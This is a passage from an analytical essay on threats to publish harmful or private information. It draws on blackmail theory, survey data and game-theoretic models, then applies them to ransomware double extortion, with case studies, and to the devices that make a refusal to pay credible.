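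Mowshowitz replied that the motive for sharing information affects whether sharing it does any good. Sharing probably helps when people think others will find the information useful, but it is probably harmful on balance when they have selected the information for leverage. He was most worried about blackmailers who want something other than money, such as a favour from a judge or a senator who would never have sold it. Legal blackmail would reward people for acquiring the ability to hurt others. He also thought powerful people were less vulnerable than Hanson supposed, because they can hide their secrets and retaliate.

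Hanson pointed out that the victims in blackmail court cases tend to be powerful. Those cases can't show who benefits from the ban because, as Mowshowitz answered, the law also deters blackmail that would never have reached court.

Hanson's argument gives little support to infohazard threats, whatever its merits for affairs. It assumes that the target has broken a norm worth enforcing. When a gang steals patients' records, the patients have usually done nothing wrong, and making them afraid of exposure wouldn't improve anyone's conduct. His argument is strongest when an organisation is hiding its own misconduct.

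Hanson had also polled people about blackmail. Respondents opposed legalising it for cash by three to one, but by twelve to one they accepted threatening to reveal someone's secret to stop that person from revealing yours. He concluded that people mostly dislike mixing money with gossip.

### What people count as blackmail

Robinson and colleagues tested such intuitions more carefully. They paid 129 people $4 each to read eleven short stories in which a man called Brian makes a demand of a man called Victor. Participants rated whether Brian deserved any criminal liability, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely). The researchers also checked whether participants understood the stories as intended, for example by asking whether they thought Brian could repeat his demand.

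| What Brian threatens | What he demands | Average rating | Berman's theory | Lindgren's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report that Victor killed a man | $1,000 | +2.5 | Crime | Crime |
| Sue Victor for damaging his car | The $1,000 repair cost | −2.5 | No crime | No crime |
| Report Victor's drinking to their employer | Sobriety, treatment and a gift to charity | −1.6 | No crime | Crime |
| Reveal that Victor's expensive cupcakes come from a packet mix | $10,000 | +1.3 | Crime | Crime |
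| Publish a damaging biography of Victor | $4,000 for the work already done | +0.2 | No crime | Crime |
| Expose Victor's cheating in a police entrance exam | $500 | +1.6 | Crime | Crime |
| Expose the same cheating | That Victor withdraw his application | −1.1 | No crime | Crime |
| Post photographs of Victor having sex | That Victor cut down an ugly tree | +2.3 | Crime | Crime |
| Tell Victor's anti-smoking boss about his cigar | $1,000 | +0.7 | Crime | Crime |
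| Report that Victor killed a man | $1 | +1.5 | Crime | Crime |
| Foreclose on Victor's mortgage, hoping to break up his marriage | A penalty that the bank allows | −0.5 | Crime | No crime |

These results don't fit Hanson's explanation. Participants accepted a demand for cash when Victor owed it, and they strongly condemned the threat over the tree, which involved no money. Their judgments seem to have depended on whether the demand had anything to do with the secret. They would punish Brian for taking $500 to hide the cheating, but not for making the cheat withdraw.

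Opinions on the biography were so divided that the researchers left it out of their scores. On the other ten stories, Berman's theory matched the average verdict nine times and Lindgren's eight. Berman's only miss was the banker, whom 51 per cent would not punish and 40 per cent would. Participants apparently didn't think a bad motive was enough to justify punishment when Brian was using a power his employer had given him.

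The rule in the Model Penal Code, a template for many American states' laws, matched all ten. It forbids threats to expose a shameful secret or accuse someone of a crime. But it excuses a person who believes the secret is true and wants only to make the other person act in a way "reasonably related" to it, such as by righting a wrong or staying out of a job he isn't fit for.

The scores are somewhat inflated because two of the ten stories, the $1,000 demand over the killing and the lawsuit, were screening questions on which all the theories agreed, and the researchers excluded the 35 people who gave the "wrong" answer to either. Of these, 21 had not favoured punishing Brian in the standard blackmail case, so the published averages may understate support for legal blackmail. The researchers reply that the excluded people's other answers looked close to random. The participants were also young,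 averaging 25, and had responded to flyers and an email list, so they may not represent the public.

### When publication is wrong in itself

Explaining what is wrong with most infohazard threats doesn't require a theory of blackmail, because publishing the information would itself be wrong. In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, White defends the principle that if an act would be wrong, it is normally wrong to threaten it to get one's way. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee whose reports are late, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose the tyres than the job.

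White argues that a threat to disclose is coercive because it makes the target responsible for ensuring that the threatener behaves decently, which he ought to do anyway. If a thief threatens to release a pathogen's genetic sequence unless a government pays, he makes the government responsible for whether he endangers strangers, a responsibility it should not have to bear.

This brings the case close to ordinary extortion. Westen says the same of many cases the law calls blackmail, because the threatened act is itself unlawful, though not always criminal. Publishing stolen patient records would violate the patients' privacy whatever the thief's reasons, so nobody has to examine his motives as Berman and Rivlin do. Levy's concern with fear also applies here, including to patients who never received a demand. The fraud account still covers only a thief who is bluffing or undecided.

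Lindgren's account fits this case less well. His blackmailer demands money to keep a secret that the victim's wife or the police would want to hear, while the patients want the thief to keep quiet. The thief is still using something that belongs to others, because the patients have more right than he does to decide what happens to their records. But he threatens to wrong them by disclosing the records, whereas Lindgren's blackmailer wrongs third parties by agreeing to conceal information.

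The paradox still partly applies, because publishing dangerous information isn't always illegal. The board that reviewed the H5N1 papers had no legal power to stop their publication. If a virologist had demanded money to withhold such a paper, a prosecutor would have had to explain why threatening to do something lawful was a crime. The moral question would still be easier than in the case of the affair, provided that publication would do more harm than good.

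### What a policy of refusal should cover

A target with a no-concessions policy must be able to recognise a threat, and she can't do so from the payoffs alone. In the file game, she can pay 30 or lose 100. A patient who can pay 30 for a drug or suffer 100 from a disease has the same payoffs, but he would be foolish to refuse on principle. The two cases differ in what would have happened if the other party had never made a proposal. That default outcome is no longer available to the target by the time she reads the letter. Defining it is the difficult part, and the advice "don't give in to blackmail" leaves that to intuition.

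Yudkowsky's criterion for coercion is whether the other party would do the harm in order to influence the target. To apply it, one can imagine that the target couldn't respond. The thief would then have no reason to publish. The drug company still wouldn't give its product away, and the patient would be as ill as if the company didn't exist.

The criterion also separates threats from warnings. Schelling's price-cutting firm is only giving a warning. A thief with a newspaper ready to buy the file is in a similar position. Publishing it would wrong the target, but he still has a reason to do so if she refuses to pay. A policy of refusal can deter people who act only because they hope the target will pay, but it has much less effect on those with another buyer.

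Hard bargaining is more difficult to classify. White's examples include a car buyer who will go elsewhere unless the dealer adds a warranty, and an employee who will leave unless he gets a promotion. If they would really prefer leaving to accepting the current terms, they are describing their alternatives. But the buyer might be happy with the car as it is and walk out only to put pressure on the dealer. This is a threat by Yudkowsky's criterion but not by the moral baseline, because the dealer had no right to the sale. The moral baseline is more sensible here, since a dealer who refused to bargain with such buyers would lose good business.

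The moral baseline can also miss coercion. In another of White's cases, a writer threatens to destroy the only copy of his manuscript unless a woman goes out with him. The manuscript is his to destroy, but he is plainly using her concern for him to force her to agree. Under Yudkowsky's criterion, this threat is coercive. A target does better to use both tests, and to treat a demand that fails both as a clear case for refusal.

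A target may make concessions to someone who would act anyway, so threateners have a reason to pretend that they would. A thief might announce that a file will become public on Friday whatever happens, and then undermine that claim by mentioning that a payment could change his mind. The target can also ask what the thief would gain by publishing, and whether he has published similar material without asking for money.

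### Deadlines and ultimatums

Suppose a security researcher finds a flaw in the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders, and tells the software company that she will publish in 90 days. If she would publish even knowing that the company would do nothing, because manufacturers need to know that their screening is unreliable, she is giving a warning. This is true even though she may well have chosen the date to put pressure on the company, which at first sight makes it a threat by Yudkowsky's criterion. The company would gain nothing by leaving the flaw in place to show that it doesn't give in.

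Offering to keep quiet for $50,000 would be different. If manufacturers need to know about the flaw, she is offering to leave them at risk in exchange for money. If they don't, she has little reason to publish except to punish the company for not paying. A request to be paid for her time is harder to judge. It resembles the demand over the biography, for which 49 per cent of participants would have punished Brian, 35 per cent would not have and 16 per cent were unsure.

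She might instead ask for a reward before describing the flaw, planning to say nothing if the company declines. By the statistical baseline this is an offer, since refusing would leave the company no worse off than if she had never looked. But someone who thinks she has a duty to report the flaw, because it could help a customer order a pathogen's DNA, would call her request a threat to neglect that duty.

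The case for a deadline also depends on what others can do once they know about the danger. A software company can repair a program in 90 days, and its customers can install the new version. If a virologist set a date for publishing a method of making a virus spread more easily, the public would have no comparable protection. Giving notice wouldn't justify publication that would mainly help attackers.

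A whistleblower's ultimatum usually concerns the target's own misconduct. Suppose an employee discovers that her company is hiding a dangerous product fault and says she will go to the regulator unless it fixes the fault within a month. The company may regard her report as an information hazard in Bostrom's broad sense, but it has no right to keep its customers in danger, so exposure would leave it no worse off than it ought to be. If she would go to the regulator even knowing that the company would ignore her ultimatum, she is also giving a warning.

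The closest stories in the survey are about drinking at work and withdrawing from the police exam, and participants opposed punishing Brian in both. But under Robinson and colleagues' 2010 classification, 14 of the 52 American jurisdictions would have treated both as crimes, because their laws covered demands for actions as well as money and had no exception for this kind of demand.

Under Lindgren's theory, both demands would also be wrong, because Brian privately decides what an employer or the police should have decided. The whistleblower's offer of silence has the same problem, since people already injured by the fault might never learn what caused their injuries, and the regulator might have demanded more than a repair. She could avoid this problem by reporting the fault whether or not the company fixes it. If she asked for money instead of a repair, the company would have good reason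 to refuse, but it would still have to fix the fault.

A whistleblower can also make an infohazard threat. Suppose an employee says she will publish the data from a dangerous virus project unless her laboratory ends the project. She may be right that it should end. But publishing the data would spread the danger she objects to, so she could hardly want that for its own sake, and she would be putting strangers at risk to pressure her employer. The laboratory can treat this as a threat and still ask someone independent to examine her complaint.

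## What a payment buys when the threat is to publish

A target who has recognised a threat still has to work out what paying would get her. In a kidnapping this is fairly clear. The kidnapper holds one person, the family can see whether that person comes home, and after the release he has to catch someone else before he can make a new demand.

A stolen file is different because the thief can keep a copy when he returns it. He can say that he has deleted every copy, but he can't prove it. After the target pays, he can sell the file to someone else or demand more money from her. He loses the power to demand more only if he publishes the file, because she won't pay to suppress something that anyone can read. He may keep the file private after she pays mainly because he hopes for another payment, as in Shavell and Spier's model.

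Ransomware gangs make both kinds of promise. They encrypt a victim's files and sell the key. Many also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, a method known as double extortion, which a gang called Maze began using in November 2019. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a report from Coveware by Veeam, a company that helps victims respond, points out that a victim can test a key immediately, while someone who pays for deletion may get only a chat message. Even good evidence of deletion covers only one copy, and the gang's partners may have others.

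In February 2024 British, American and other police forces raided LockBit, then a leading ransomware gang, and found data that victims had paid it to delete. Many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it had a strong financial reason to keep its promises. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), that advice had seemed reasonable given the outcomes visible at the time.

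### When paying is worth it

In the file game, the threatener demanded 30 and the target stood to lose 100 if he published. The game assumed that he would keep quiet once she paid. Without that assumption, she needs two estimates. Let *f* be the chance of publication after she pays, and *q* the chance after she refuses. Paying costs her 30 + 100*f* on average, and refusing costs her 100*q*. Paying is better only if

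30 + 100*f* < 100*q*,

which means that *q* must exceed *f* by more than 0.3.

Suppose *f* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.7. Her expected loss is 80 if she pays and 70 if she refuses, so she should refuse, even though refusing makes publication more likely. Paying would cut the risk of publication by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20 to her, but the price is 30. If *f* were only 0.1, her expected loss would be 40 if she paid and 70 if she refused, so she should pay, and any price up to 60 would be worth paying. If *q* were 0.25, she should refuse even a threatener who was certain to keep his word, because she would be spending 30 to avoid an expected loss of 25.

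So it isn't enough to know that criminals are untrustworthy, which affects *f*, or that this gang usually carries out its threats, which affects *q*. Ray Umerley, Coveware's head of information security, makes a similar point when he tells boards to ask whether payment would change the probability, timing or severity of the harm. Timing matters when a secret goes out of date. A company hiding a merger until it is announced needs only a few weeks of silence, but a pathogen's genetic sequence may stay dangerous for decades.

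The 100 should include only losses that silence would prevent. A hospital that has to tell its patients about the theft will face their anger whether or not it pays. If the target would lose 60 of the 100 even without publication, a payment that cuts the risk from 0.7 to 0.1 saves her 0.6 × 40, or 24, and is no longer worth 30. The rule also assumes a one-off demand, so it leaves out what the next threatener learns from a payment.

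### Why threateners keep their word

*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models a gang that has locked a victim's data. The victim pays or refuses, and the gang then returns the data or destroys it. Returning the data takes some effort, while destroying it takes almost none.

Their first proposition covers a gang with no working reputation for honesty, perhaps because it is anonymous. Once it has the money, it gains nothing from the effort of returning the data. The victim foresees this and refuses to pay. The gang then destroys the data, because carrying out threats still makes its later threats more believable.

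In the second proposition, future victims can learn how the gang behaved. The gang gains trust by returning the data and loses it by cheating. If that difference in trust is worth more to the gang than the cost of returning the data, it will keep its word. A victim should then pay any ransom she can afford that is less than the data is worth to her.

The same reasoning applies to a threat to publish, but the thief gives up more by keeping his promise, and a broken promise is harder to detect. Suppose a thief has promised to delete a file, a buyer offers him 10 for it, and he would lose 40 in future payments if people found out about the sale. He gains by keeping his promise only if the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent. Victims notice a useless key within hours and usually notice publication too, but they may never trace a private sale. The thief's concern for his reputation therefore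 protects victims better against open publication than against a private sale, so it offers little protection if the file is a pathogen sequence and one buyer is enough to do the damage. In an earlier model by Li and Liao, a gang could earn more by selling the data than it would gain in reputation by deleting it.

A gang also has a reputation for punishing refusal, which raises *q*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that after the Swiss train maker Stadler Rail refused to pay $12.3 million, the gang Everest published 201 gigabytes of its data. Publishing the data brought Everest no money from Stadler, but it may have frightened the gang's next target.

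These incentives are weak for gangs that don't expect to keep operating under the same name. GuidePoint Security's *Awkward Adolescence* concludes from the firm's casework that small, immature groups are much more likely to deceive victims and demand more money after being paid. Attackers working alone or in very small groups made up 17 per cent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13 per cent in the first. Allison Nixon, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), warned against trusting one group, SLSH, to destroy stolen data, partly because it differs from the traditional Russian gangs.

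### Whether the threatener has the file

A target may be paying for the silence of someone who has little to reveal. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) models the theft. A thief already inside a network chooses a route out and how many rounds to spread the copying over, since slower copying is less likely to set off an alarm. The defender chooses how sensitive to make the alarms. Sensitive alarms catch most theft but also waste money on false alerts. An alarm stops the theft, but the thief keeps what he has already copied. In the paper's first example, when both sides play their best strategies, the thief escapes with an average of 1.1 of the 20 units of data. The model ends before any demand is made, but a thief with that little data could still claim to have all of it.

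*Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) studies that kind of claim. In its model, a gang has locked the victim's files and may also have copied them. The gang knows whether it copied them, but the victim knows only the odds. The gang can send evidence of theft, such as a list of files, which is easier if the theft was real. The victim then pays or refuses.

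Meurs and his co-authors find five possible equilibria. In two, only gangs that really stole data send evidence, because faking it costs too much. In two more, no gang sends evidence, and the victim pays in one and refuses in the other. In the fifth, every gang claims to have stolen data and the victim pays. They consider the fifth the most likely, using figures loosely based on real cases. They assume that recovering without a key costs the victim 20, that publication costs 10, that paying brings 10 in legal and other costs on top of the ransom, and that there is a 60 per cent chance the theft was real.

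A victim who knew that the gang had her data would pay up to 20, which is 20 for the key plus 10 to prevent publication, minus 10 for the costs of paying. If she knew that it had nothing, she would pay up to 10. Since she can't tell, she counts 60 per cent of the loss from publication and pays up to 16. Her uncertainty therefore raises the most a bluffer can get by 6 and lowers the most a real thief can get by 4. Most of the ransom is for the key. If the gang had not locked her files, she would pay nothing in this example even if she were sure of the theft, because the costs of paying would equal the benefit of silence.

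In the model, making fake evidence more expensive can also increase the gang's profit, which is a reason to be careful about doing so. In one example, raising the cost of fake evidence from 2.5 to 7.5 increases the gang's average profit from 3.95 to 4.95, because victims start to trust the evidence and real thieves can charge more.

Meurs and colleagues also examined 452 attacks from the files of the Dutch police and a response company. In half of them, nobody could establish even afterwards whether the gang had taken data. Where the gang probably had taken data, the average demand after bargaining was about €1.8 million, compared with €135,000 where it had not. One victim had working backups but saw a list of stolen files and paid solely to stop their publication. Another used such a list to judge that the files didn't matter and refused to pay, and the gang published them.

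Two other victims doubted the gang's claim and refused to pay, and nothing appeared on its site. The gang may have been bluffing, but police officers told the researchers that gangs sometimes publish only large organisations' data, to build a reputation for attacking prominent targets. A small company's *q* may therefore be lower than a gang's record suggests.

### Payments that did not end the matter

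Change Healthcare, an American health technology company, paid a ransomware gang in 2024 after hackers stole medical data on about 192 million people. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, told the US Senate that the ransom was $22 million. Ransomware gangs often have partners carry out the break-in for a share of the ransom, and this gang fell out with its partners. According to Origo's *Ha fizetünk a hackereknek, jó eséllyel tovább fognak zsarolni* (2026), the company paid the two groups separately to keep the records off the internet. The group that received the first payment could not make promises on behalf of everyone who held the data.

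PowerSchool sells software that schools across North America use to keep student records. After an intruder copied data on students and teachers in December 2024, the company paid and received a video that appeared to show the data being deleted. In May 2025 someone used the same data to demand money from individual school districts, including Toronto's. The districts had not made the first payment, but their students' records could still be used to threaten them.

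Similar cases followed in 2026. Klue, a market research company, told customers in June that a group called Icarus was deleting their stolen data, reportedly after a ransom payment. Cyber Daily reported that Icarus then warned Klue about a second group, which was threatening Klue's customers and may have stolen some of the data from Icarus. Also in June, a gang called The Gentlemen attacked MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, which paid it to delete the stolen data. Infosecurity Magazine reported that by October the gang was listing MIP's clients on its leak site to make them pay too. Paying did not protect MIP even though The Gentlemen was a well-known gang, the second most active of the quarter.

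Paying even an honest threatener may not be worthwhile if others have copies of the file. Suppose publication would do the target 100 units of harm and the payment would do her 30. The threatener will certainly keep quiet if she pays and has a 70 per cent chance of publishing if she refuses. If he has the only copy, her expected loss is 30 if she pays and 70 if she refuses. Now suppose there is also a 60 per cent chance that someone else will release the file whatever he does. Her expected loss is then 90 if she pays (30 from the payment and 60 from the possible leak). If she refuses, it is 88, because there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them publishes. With these numbers, she should refuse if the chance of a leak from elsewhere is above about 57 per cent.

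### How often threateners break their promises

*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that gangs usually keep their word. Among 481 attacks between 2019 and the end of 2022, 119 victims paid. Three never received a key, and eight received one that was late or only partly worked. At least nine (7.6 per cent) faced a further demand, but none of those demands was over stolen data that the gang had failed to delete. One victim persuaded a gang to hand over missing keys by warning it about the damage to its reputation.

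Surveys by security companies give much worse figures. Proofpoint (2026) surveyed 953 security professionals and found that 37 per cent of organisations that paid faced additional demands. If the target in the file game expects a 37 per cent chance of a second demand for 30, and would pay it, her expected payment rises to about 41. An older survey by Venafi, summarised by Dissent (2022) in *Ransomware extortion doesn’t stop after paying the ransom*, comes closer to estimating *f*. It found that 18 per cent of victims who paid still had their data exposed on the dark web. At that rate, the target should pay 30 only if she thinks *q* is above 48 per cent.

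Joe Hoosech, who handles attacks for the insurer Cowbell, gave a more favourable estimate in IT Brew's *What happens after a company pays a ransom?*. He thought that 75 to 80 per cent of organisations that paid got their data back and suffered no leak. The rest may include organisations that suffered no leak but couldn't recover all their data, because Hoosech also said that decryption keys fail to recover everything in about a quarter of cases.

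Coveware has been the firmest critic of paying to suppress stolen data. It said that doing so has "de minimis to zero utility", in a statement reported by Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. In its 2026 report, Coveware is more cautious and accepts that payment may reduce the risk of release in the short or medium term.

Some of the disagreement comes from how cases become known. Victims whose payment bought silence have good reason to say nothing, and broken promises make news, so the well-known cases make payment look worse than it is. Police files omit victims who never went to the police, and a response company's clients are victims who can afford expert help. Proofpoint and Venafi sell security products, and their surveys rely on what respondents chose to report. Coveware says its cases are not a representative sample.

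Estimating *q* is even harder. Organisations that pay may have more sensitive data than those that refuse, so what happened to the refusers doesn't show what would have happened to the payers if they had refused.

Some broken promises also stay hidden for years. Before the 2024 raid, a LockBit victim who had paid and seen no leak would have reported in a survey that the gang had kept its promise.

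## How a refusal to pay is made credible in advance

A target is better off if threateners believe she will never pay, even if paying would benefit her in a particular case. But in the file game, once she receives a letter from a threatener who has bound himself to publish if she refuses, she loses 100 by refusing and only 30 by paying. So she has good reason to promise in advance that she will refuse, but also to break that promise once the letter arrives. The threatener can see this too, so a promise alone does little to discourage him.

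Calling a promise to refuse a policy doesn't make it more credible. The philosopher Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, imagines a blackmailer, John, who is very good at predicting what his victim Patrick will do. John would leave Patrick alone if he expected a refusal, so Patrick would gain by adopting a policy of refusing. But Patrick could drop the policy once the demand arrived, when he would be better off doing so, and John can predict that too.

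Patrick needs something that will hold him to his refusal after the demand arrives. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes precommitment devices as arrangements that make it impossible to go back on a plan or attach a severe penalty to doing so. She adds that a suitable device may be hard to find, and that people who know they need one may put off looking. A hospital that has never received a ransom demand could easily do the same.

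### Giving up the power to pay

The surest way to make a refusal credible is to have no means of giving in. Schelling (1980, first published 1960) collected everyday examples in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Police officers carry numbered traffic tickets that they can't erase, so there is no point in threatening an officer who has written down the licence number before speaking to the driver. Banks put time locks on their vaults. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm, and many universities don't let instructors change a grade once they have recorded it.

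In the file game, a target who can't raise 30 can't pay, so a threatener who knows this doesn't send the threat.

Making oneself unable to pay fails if somebody else can pay. A company may freeze its own accounts but still have a parent company, an insurer or a worried customer who could pay for it. (Schelling suggested, not very seriously, a law confining a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper couldn't reach them.) It also fails if the threatener will accept something other than money, such as a password or the withdrawal of a lawsuit. And if he hasn't noticed that the target can't pay, or has already committed himself to carrying out the threat, she loses 100 instead of 30.

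### Penalties for paying

A target who is still able to pay can make paying more expensive. Like Schelling's house buyer, she could bet a friend that she won't pay. If she stakes more than 70, paying a demand for 30 would cost her over 100 in total, so she would rather refuse.

But the threatener can ask for less. If she stakes 80, she would still pay any demand below 20, and he profits from anything above 5. To make every profitable demand unacceptable, she has to stake at least 95.

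Schelling also saw that the other party to a bet can agree to cancel it. Suppose the target has bet a friend 95 that she won't pay, and the threatener demands 30. Her friend wins nothing if she refuses, so he should accept 10 to cancel the bet. She then pays 40 in total and avoids losing 100. A threatener who expects this won't be deterred by the bet. Schelling's remedies were to bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much, or to bet with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

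Pruss's solution relies on an agent who can add penalties to his own choices but can't remove them. Such an agent, Patrick, might build a robot that gives him a painful shock if he pays a blackmailer. When a demand arrived, he would want to switch the robot off but couldn't. He could build a second robot to punish him for refusing, making payment the lesser evil again, but this would only leave him worse off. The difficulty for real people is finding a penalty they can't remove.

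The law can make a refusal more credible than a friend can, because a target usually can't pay the state for permission to break it. A legal ban, such as the one Britain has planned for public bodies, makes payment an offence. How well it deters payment depends on the chance of being caught. If the authorities discover half of all illegal payments, the fine in the file game has to be at least 190 to have the same effect as a penalty of 95 that is certain to be imposed.

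Payments for silence are probably among the hardest to discover. Neither side wants to talk, and the payment has no visible result that the target must explain, such as the return of a kidnapped relative. The payment also lets the threatener make a second threat, to reveal that the target broke the law by paying.

### Handing over the decision

The target can also let someone else decide. Schelling distinguished two ways of using an agent. One is to give the agent instructions that are hard to change, as when a legislature limits what its negotiators may concede and then adjourns. The other is to choose an agent with different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a driver can, because it has to maintain its reputation for future disputes.

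If an insurer agrees to cover everything the target would lose from publication but won't reimburse a ransom, the target compares paying 30 with losing nothing, and refuses. Schelling thought that visibly sharing the risk in this way might deter the threatener altogether.

But the insurer now stands to lose the 100, so it might pay the threatener 30 itself. It has a reason to refuse only if it expects paying to lead to more than 70 in extra claims, from this client or others. An insurer with thousands of clients is more likely to expect that than one with a handful. Insurance also can't fully cover distress, and no insurer can compensate for the harm from a published pathogen sequence.

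A target can make its refusal more credible by giving the decision to someone who would lose nothing from publication and would lose their job for paying. This works only if the target can't dismiss or overrule that person, which it still can if its board is able to meet by telephone within an hour.

### Public pledges

Organisations that can't bind themselves in these ways can still stake their reputation on refusing. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests publicly announcing that one will never give in, so that giving in would damage one's credibility. In the file game, such an announcement works like the bet, except that nobody can cancel it for a fee.

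Schelling thought that commitments usually have to rest on a principle to be convincing. A target who says she will pay at most 20 can be asked why she won't pay 21, so a rule of never paying is easier to hold to. He also noted that people who want to back down look for an excuse, and that their opponents may help them find one. For example, a threatener might offer to call his ransom a consulting fee, which would let a company pay him and still say that it never pays extortionists.

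A pledge of reputation also needs an audience that can see both the original position and the outcome. This is its main weakness against infohazard threats, because the threatener is selling silence. A company can declare that it never pays, then pay quietly and keep its reputation unless someone reveals the payment.

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase responded to an extortion attempt by making it public. Criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' data, including names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Coinbase (2025) reported receiving an email on 11 May that demanded money in exchange for not disclosing the data. In *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), published four days later, the company refused to pay the $20 million demanded. It offered the same sum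 as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction, and promised to reimburse customers the criminals had tricked into sending money.

The refusal came too late to prevent that demand, but it gave the company less reason to pay later. Coinbase had told its customers about the theft, so a payment would have bought much less secrecy, and paying after a public refusal would have been humiliating. The reward also made refusal more dangerous for the threateners. If a threatener in the file game expected every refusal to bring a reward, and the greater risk of arrest reduced his expected payoff by 10, he would lose 25 from a refusal and gain 25 from a payment, so the threat would be worthwhile only if he thought payment more likely than not.

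Fortune (2025) reported that the breach could cost Coinbase between $180 million and $400 million in repairs and reimbursements. That is far more than the $20 million the criminals demanded, but buying their silence would have prevented only part of the cost. They had collected the data so that they could pose as Coinbase and trick its customers, which they could do without publishing anything.

It is hard to tell whether Coinbase's refusal deterred anyone. TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* described another case in 2025, in which a contractor improperly viewed the data of about 30 Coinbase customers, but mentioned no ransom demand. In April 2026 criminals threatened to release material about some 2,000 clients of Kraken, a rival exchange. According to Protos' *Kraken confirms extortion attempt after 2,000 clients' data stolen*, Kraken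 also refused publicly and said it would not negotiate. Coinbase's refusal therefore hadn't protected the whole industry, though nobody knows how many demands either company would have received if Coinbase had paid.

### How firm a refusal has to be

Since none of these devices makes refusal certain, a target needs to know how much doubt she can afford. If *p* is the chance that she pays, a threatener who always publishes after a refusal makes an average of

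25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 15.

This is negative below the file game's threshold of 37.5 per cent, so she doesn't have to convince him that she will certainly refuse.

The threshold for a demand of *D* is 15/(*D* + 10), so it falls as the demand rises. If the threatener asks for 95, just under her loss from publication, he needs only a 14 per cent chance of payment. A reputation that prevents small demands may therefore fail to prevent large ones.

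If threateners can't tell targets apart, *p* is the share of all targets who pay. One more target who decides to refuse barely changes that share, so she keeps receiving threats and suffers the consequences of refusing. She benefits from her decision only if threateners can recognise her.

A target who expects many threats loses 30 on each if she always pays, and 100 on each if she always refuses and the threateners always publish. Refusing therefore leaves her better off only if it cuts the number of threats to less than 30 per cent of what it would otherwise be. For example, if she faced ten threats a year, she would pay 300. If a policy of refusal reduced them to two, she would lose 200, but if it reduced them only to four, she would lose 400. If threateners carry out only 70 per cent of their threats, she loses 70 on average each time she refuses, and the policy leaves her better off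 if it cuts threats to below about 43 per cent of what they would otherwise be.

The two thresholds together show why a policy of refusal that threateners only half believe can be worse than no policy. If all threateners had the costs in the file game, a target who lowered the threateners' estimate of *p* from 0.8 to 0.5 would prevent no threats and would lose 100 each time she refused. Lowering it to 0.3 would prevent them all. Real threateners have different costs, so the number of threats would fall more gradually, but a target may still have to become much more convincing before she sees any benefit.

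### Reputation

A target who expects a series of threats might refuse the early ones, at a loss, to deter the rest. The economist Reinhard Selten found a flaw in this plan, known as the chain-store paradox. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) describes a version in which a chain faces a series of possible rivals, say, one in each town where it has a shop. Each rival in turn decides whether to enter the market. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, for a payoff of 0, or fight a price war, for a payoff of −1. If the rival stays out, the chain's payoff is more than 1. A rival gains by entering if the chain shares the market and loses if the chain fights.

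In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. The rival in the second-last town knows that a price war there can't affect what happens in the last and would only lose the chain money, so he expects it to share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights and every rival enters, even though it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few. By this logic, a target who knows she will face exactly 20 threats from committed threateners pays the twentieth, and therefore the nineteenth, and so on back to the first.

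Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that even if the chain had fought every previous rival, the next one would still confidently expect it to share. The argument requires everyone to be certain of the chain's payoffs, and to know that everyone else is certain too. Without that common knowledge, rivals can learn something from the chain's past behaviour about what it will do next.

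Kreps and Wilson therefore suppose that the rivals see a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning it would rather fight than share. A strong chain always fights. If a weak chain shares even once, rivals learn that it is weak, and every later rival enters. So a weak chain has a reason to fight while many towns remain, and rivals who understand this stay out.

In one of their examples, the rivals initially see a 10 per cent chance that the chain is strong, and each would gain as much from sharing the market as he would lose in a price war. If there were 20 towns, the first 17 rivals would stay out. The eighteenth would enter, because a weak chain would now fight only one time in three. If the chain fought him, the next rival would raise his estimate of the chance that it was strong from 10 to 25 per cent. A small chance that the chain is strong is therefore enough to protect a weak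 one for most of the game.

A target is strong if she really prefers publication to payment, perhaps because she is too proud to pay or because one of the devices above binds her. Imperfect devices are more useful than they first appear, because if some organisations can't pay and outsiders can't tell which, those that could pay have a reason to refuse early threats and pass for ones that can't.

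Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result without a chain that enjoys fighting. Rivals only have to suspect that the chain might follow a simple rule, such as always fighting. They also find that a reputation is more valuable when its owner will have more occasions to use it. In the file game, refusing a committed threatener leaves the victim 70 worse off than paying him, and each later threat the refusal prevents leaves the victim 30 better off. A refusal therefore has to prevent at least three later threats to be worthwhile. Kreps and Wilson's figures don't apply here, because they assume that the chain gains more by keeping out one rival than it loses in a fight. A government or a large hospital group might expect that many threats. A laboratory with a single dangerous dataset probably wouldn't, and once someone had published the dataset, nobody could use it to threaten the laboratory again.

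Later threateners also have to hear about the refusal and interpret it correctly. If a company refuses to pay for a file that turns out to be harmless, it has shown only that it won't pay for harmless files. And threateners have reputations of their own. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, neither side is sure of the other's payoffs, and both may keep fighting at a loss, hoping the other will give up first.

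### When a pledge of no concessions fails

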